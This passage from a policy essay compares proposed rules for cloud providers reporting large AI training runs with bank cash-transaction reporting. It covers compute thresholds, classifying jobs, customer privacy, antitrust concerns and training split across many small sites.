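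Seferis and Fist sound more optimistic, but the two papers mostly agree. Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is feasible *if* providers identify their customers and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. They support this with reasoned scenarios, not a trial on real customers. Their method would also fail if separate parts of a large run could learn with hardly any communication between them.

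Developers can have innocent reasons to use several sites. Google trained its Gemini 1 and 1.5 models across multiple data centers, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A common reason is that a very large run may need more power than one place can supply. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* by Epoch AI sketches a run that uses 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects developers to build bigger single sites first. A rule therefore can't treat using several sites as a sign of evasion, just as a bank can't assume that a shop with accounts at two banks is hiding something.

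### What should count toward the total?

Under the Form 8300 rules, a business adds up cash payments on the same deal over a long period and leaves out unrelated ones. The equivalent for AI is to add up the computation that goes into one model, as the EU and California do. A developer can do this because it knows which computing jobs belong to which model. A computing provider usually doesn't know this, so it can add up only what each customer uses.

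That total can be much larger than any one training run because it also includes experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that a project may use two to four times as much computing as its final training run. A developer whose final run takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in all and pass a 10^26 threshold, even though the final run is far below it. Heim and colleagues accept this because a customer's total still shows the most that any single run could have used.

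A provider also has to decide whether to count only training. Banks total cash in and cash out separately, which is easy because a teller can see which way the money is going. A provider can't tell so easily whether a customer is training a model, answering questions with a finished one or forecasting the weather, because all three can use the same chips.

Providers do have clues, such as how hard the chips are working and how much data passes between them. Heim and colleagues cite tests in which software used such clues to distinguish AI jobs across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. But they warn that a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting a customer to a regulator. The tests also used more uniform jobs than providers would see in practice, and none of the customers was trying to mislead the software.

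Research on that last problem has begun. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Tajdari (2026) tested over five rounds how well a monitor can recognize disguised training from physical signals alone, without seeing the customer's data.

Counting all computing use would avoid the need to classify jobs, but it would also cover companies that only run finished models. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that customer checks suit a few large customers with long training jobs. They are much harder to apply to the use of finished models, which involves huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software.

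### What the provider can't claim not to know

Unlike the banks that had no system for adding up cash in 1990, cloud companies already add up each customer's computing use, because they charge by the hour and need the total to send a bill. Customers can't easily falsify that total, and Heim and colleagues rate billing data as very difficult or impossible to alter.

The amount of computing a customer has used is easier to establish than the amount of cash a person has deposited, but the purpose of the computing is harder to see. Many cloud companies promise not to look at customers' code or data, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes looking technically impossible. If a law required providers to report only the training they knew about, the seller of the most private service would have the least to report. A threshold based on the total computing used would treat all providers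 alike.

Seferis and Fist propose a middle course. Under a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a provider would examine individual jobs from about 10^24 FLOP upward and add together a customer's jobs that might be parts of the same training run, across accounts, providers and time. If it ignored every job below 10^26 FLOP, it would have no smaller jobs to add together. The lower figure works a bit like the $500 at which some banks start recording who made a deposit.

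None of this helps much when the developer owns the chips. Google, for example, trains models in its own data centers, so it would do the counting itself and have a reason to undercount. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections by the regulator. The EU and California avoid part of the problem by making the developer responsible for its total wherever it does the work, but then the regulator has no bill from an independent provider to check that total against.

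### Would sharing totals expose customers' secrets?

Cloud customers have good reasons to want privacy. A rival could infer from a sudden rise in a developer's computing that a new model is coming, even without seeing the code. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that one think tank has judged customer checks for cloud services incompatible with other rules, such as privacy rules.

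The strongest reply is that adding up chip-hours doesn't require anyone to read the customer's data. Sharing the totals is more delicate, but providers wouldn't have to show them to each other. Seferis and Fist suggest reporting large jobs to a central body under a code instead of the customer's name. This would work only if every provider used the same code for the same customer, so someone would still have to match the names. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, which lets companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists.

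Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it restricts what competitors may tell each other. Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance. They cited as a precedent an earlier statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed system for sharing cyber-threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Cloud companies would probably want something firmer, like the protection from liability that Section 314(b) gives banks, before they joined a register.

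Customers flagged by mistake might one day be able to clear themselves without revealing confidential information. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that issue a kind of receipt for each job. The weather forecaster in the table could combine a month's receipts to prove that its chips did no AI work, without revealing its forecasts. An AI developer could use receipts to show that none of its jobs belonged to a run above the threshold, and that those jobs accounted for all of its data centers' computing capacity. A shopkeeper can't do the same with cash, because she can't prove that she has no other banknotes.

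### How many reports would there be?

Egan and Heim expected their scheme to impose a light burden. At a threshold near the size of GPT-4's training run, it would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. They also expected most customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it, so few would need close monitoring. By contrast, banks and other institutions file about 56,000 currency transaction reports a day.

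This holds only while the threshold stays high. A customer can use more than 10^24 FLOP in a year with 100 chips, so a threshold at that level would cover many ordinary businesses. Even a threshold that starts high will cover more customers as computing gets cheaper, much as inflation has brought more cash transactions above $10,000. Egan and Heim therefore wanted the government to review the threshold regularly.

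Tan is more worried about the cost. Cloud companies would do most of the checking, because BIS already struggles to enforce its rules on physical chips. The expense might lead foreign data centers to buy Chinese chips instead. Tan suggests starting with strict checks on companies already under US restrictions and auditing other customers only when they pass a computing threshold. That seems sensible, although the restricted companies are also the most likely to rent under another name.

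### What if the work moves to many small sites?

A register of large providers can't count computing that happens elsewhere. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that training thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters of chips and if models below the threshold are safe. Training spread over many small sites would undermine the first condition. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a more skeptical researcher, Mueller, who calls AI computing "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general.

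Mueller's view seems too pessimistic for now. Kryś and colleagues point out that the new methods change where the chips can be but not how many operations a model needs, so the developer still has to obtain a great many chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that training over many small sites is feasible but can cost about three times as much. It recommends tracking chips, registering clusters, examining companies' accounts and encouraging whistleblowers.

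*The Closing Window* suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or lowering the size at which monitoring starts. The second option has the same drawback as a lower cash threshold. Starting at 100 chips instead of 1,000 would cover more hidden training, but also more universities, hospitals and small companies that have nothing to do with leading AI models.

Lawmakers could also ban developers from splitting a run to evade a report, just as the crime of structuring covers splitting cash transactions to evade one. The ban would apply across any number of providers, sites or months, and it wouldn't require monitoring small customers. Prosecutors would still have to prove the developer's purpose. Accepting a slower and more expensive run on scattered chips would look suspicious, but a developer might well have done so because it couldn't get enough electricity in one place.
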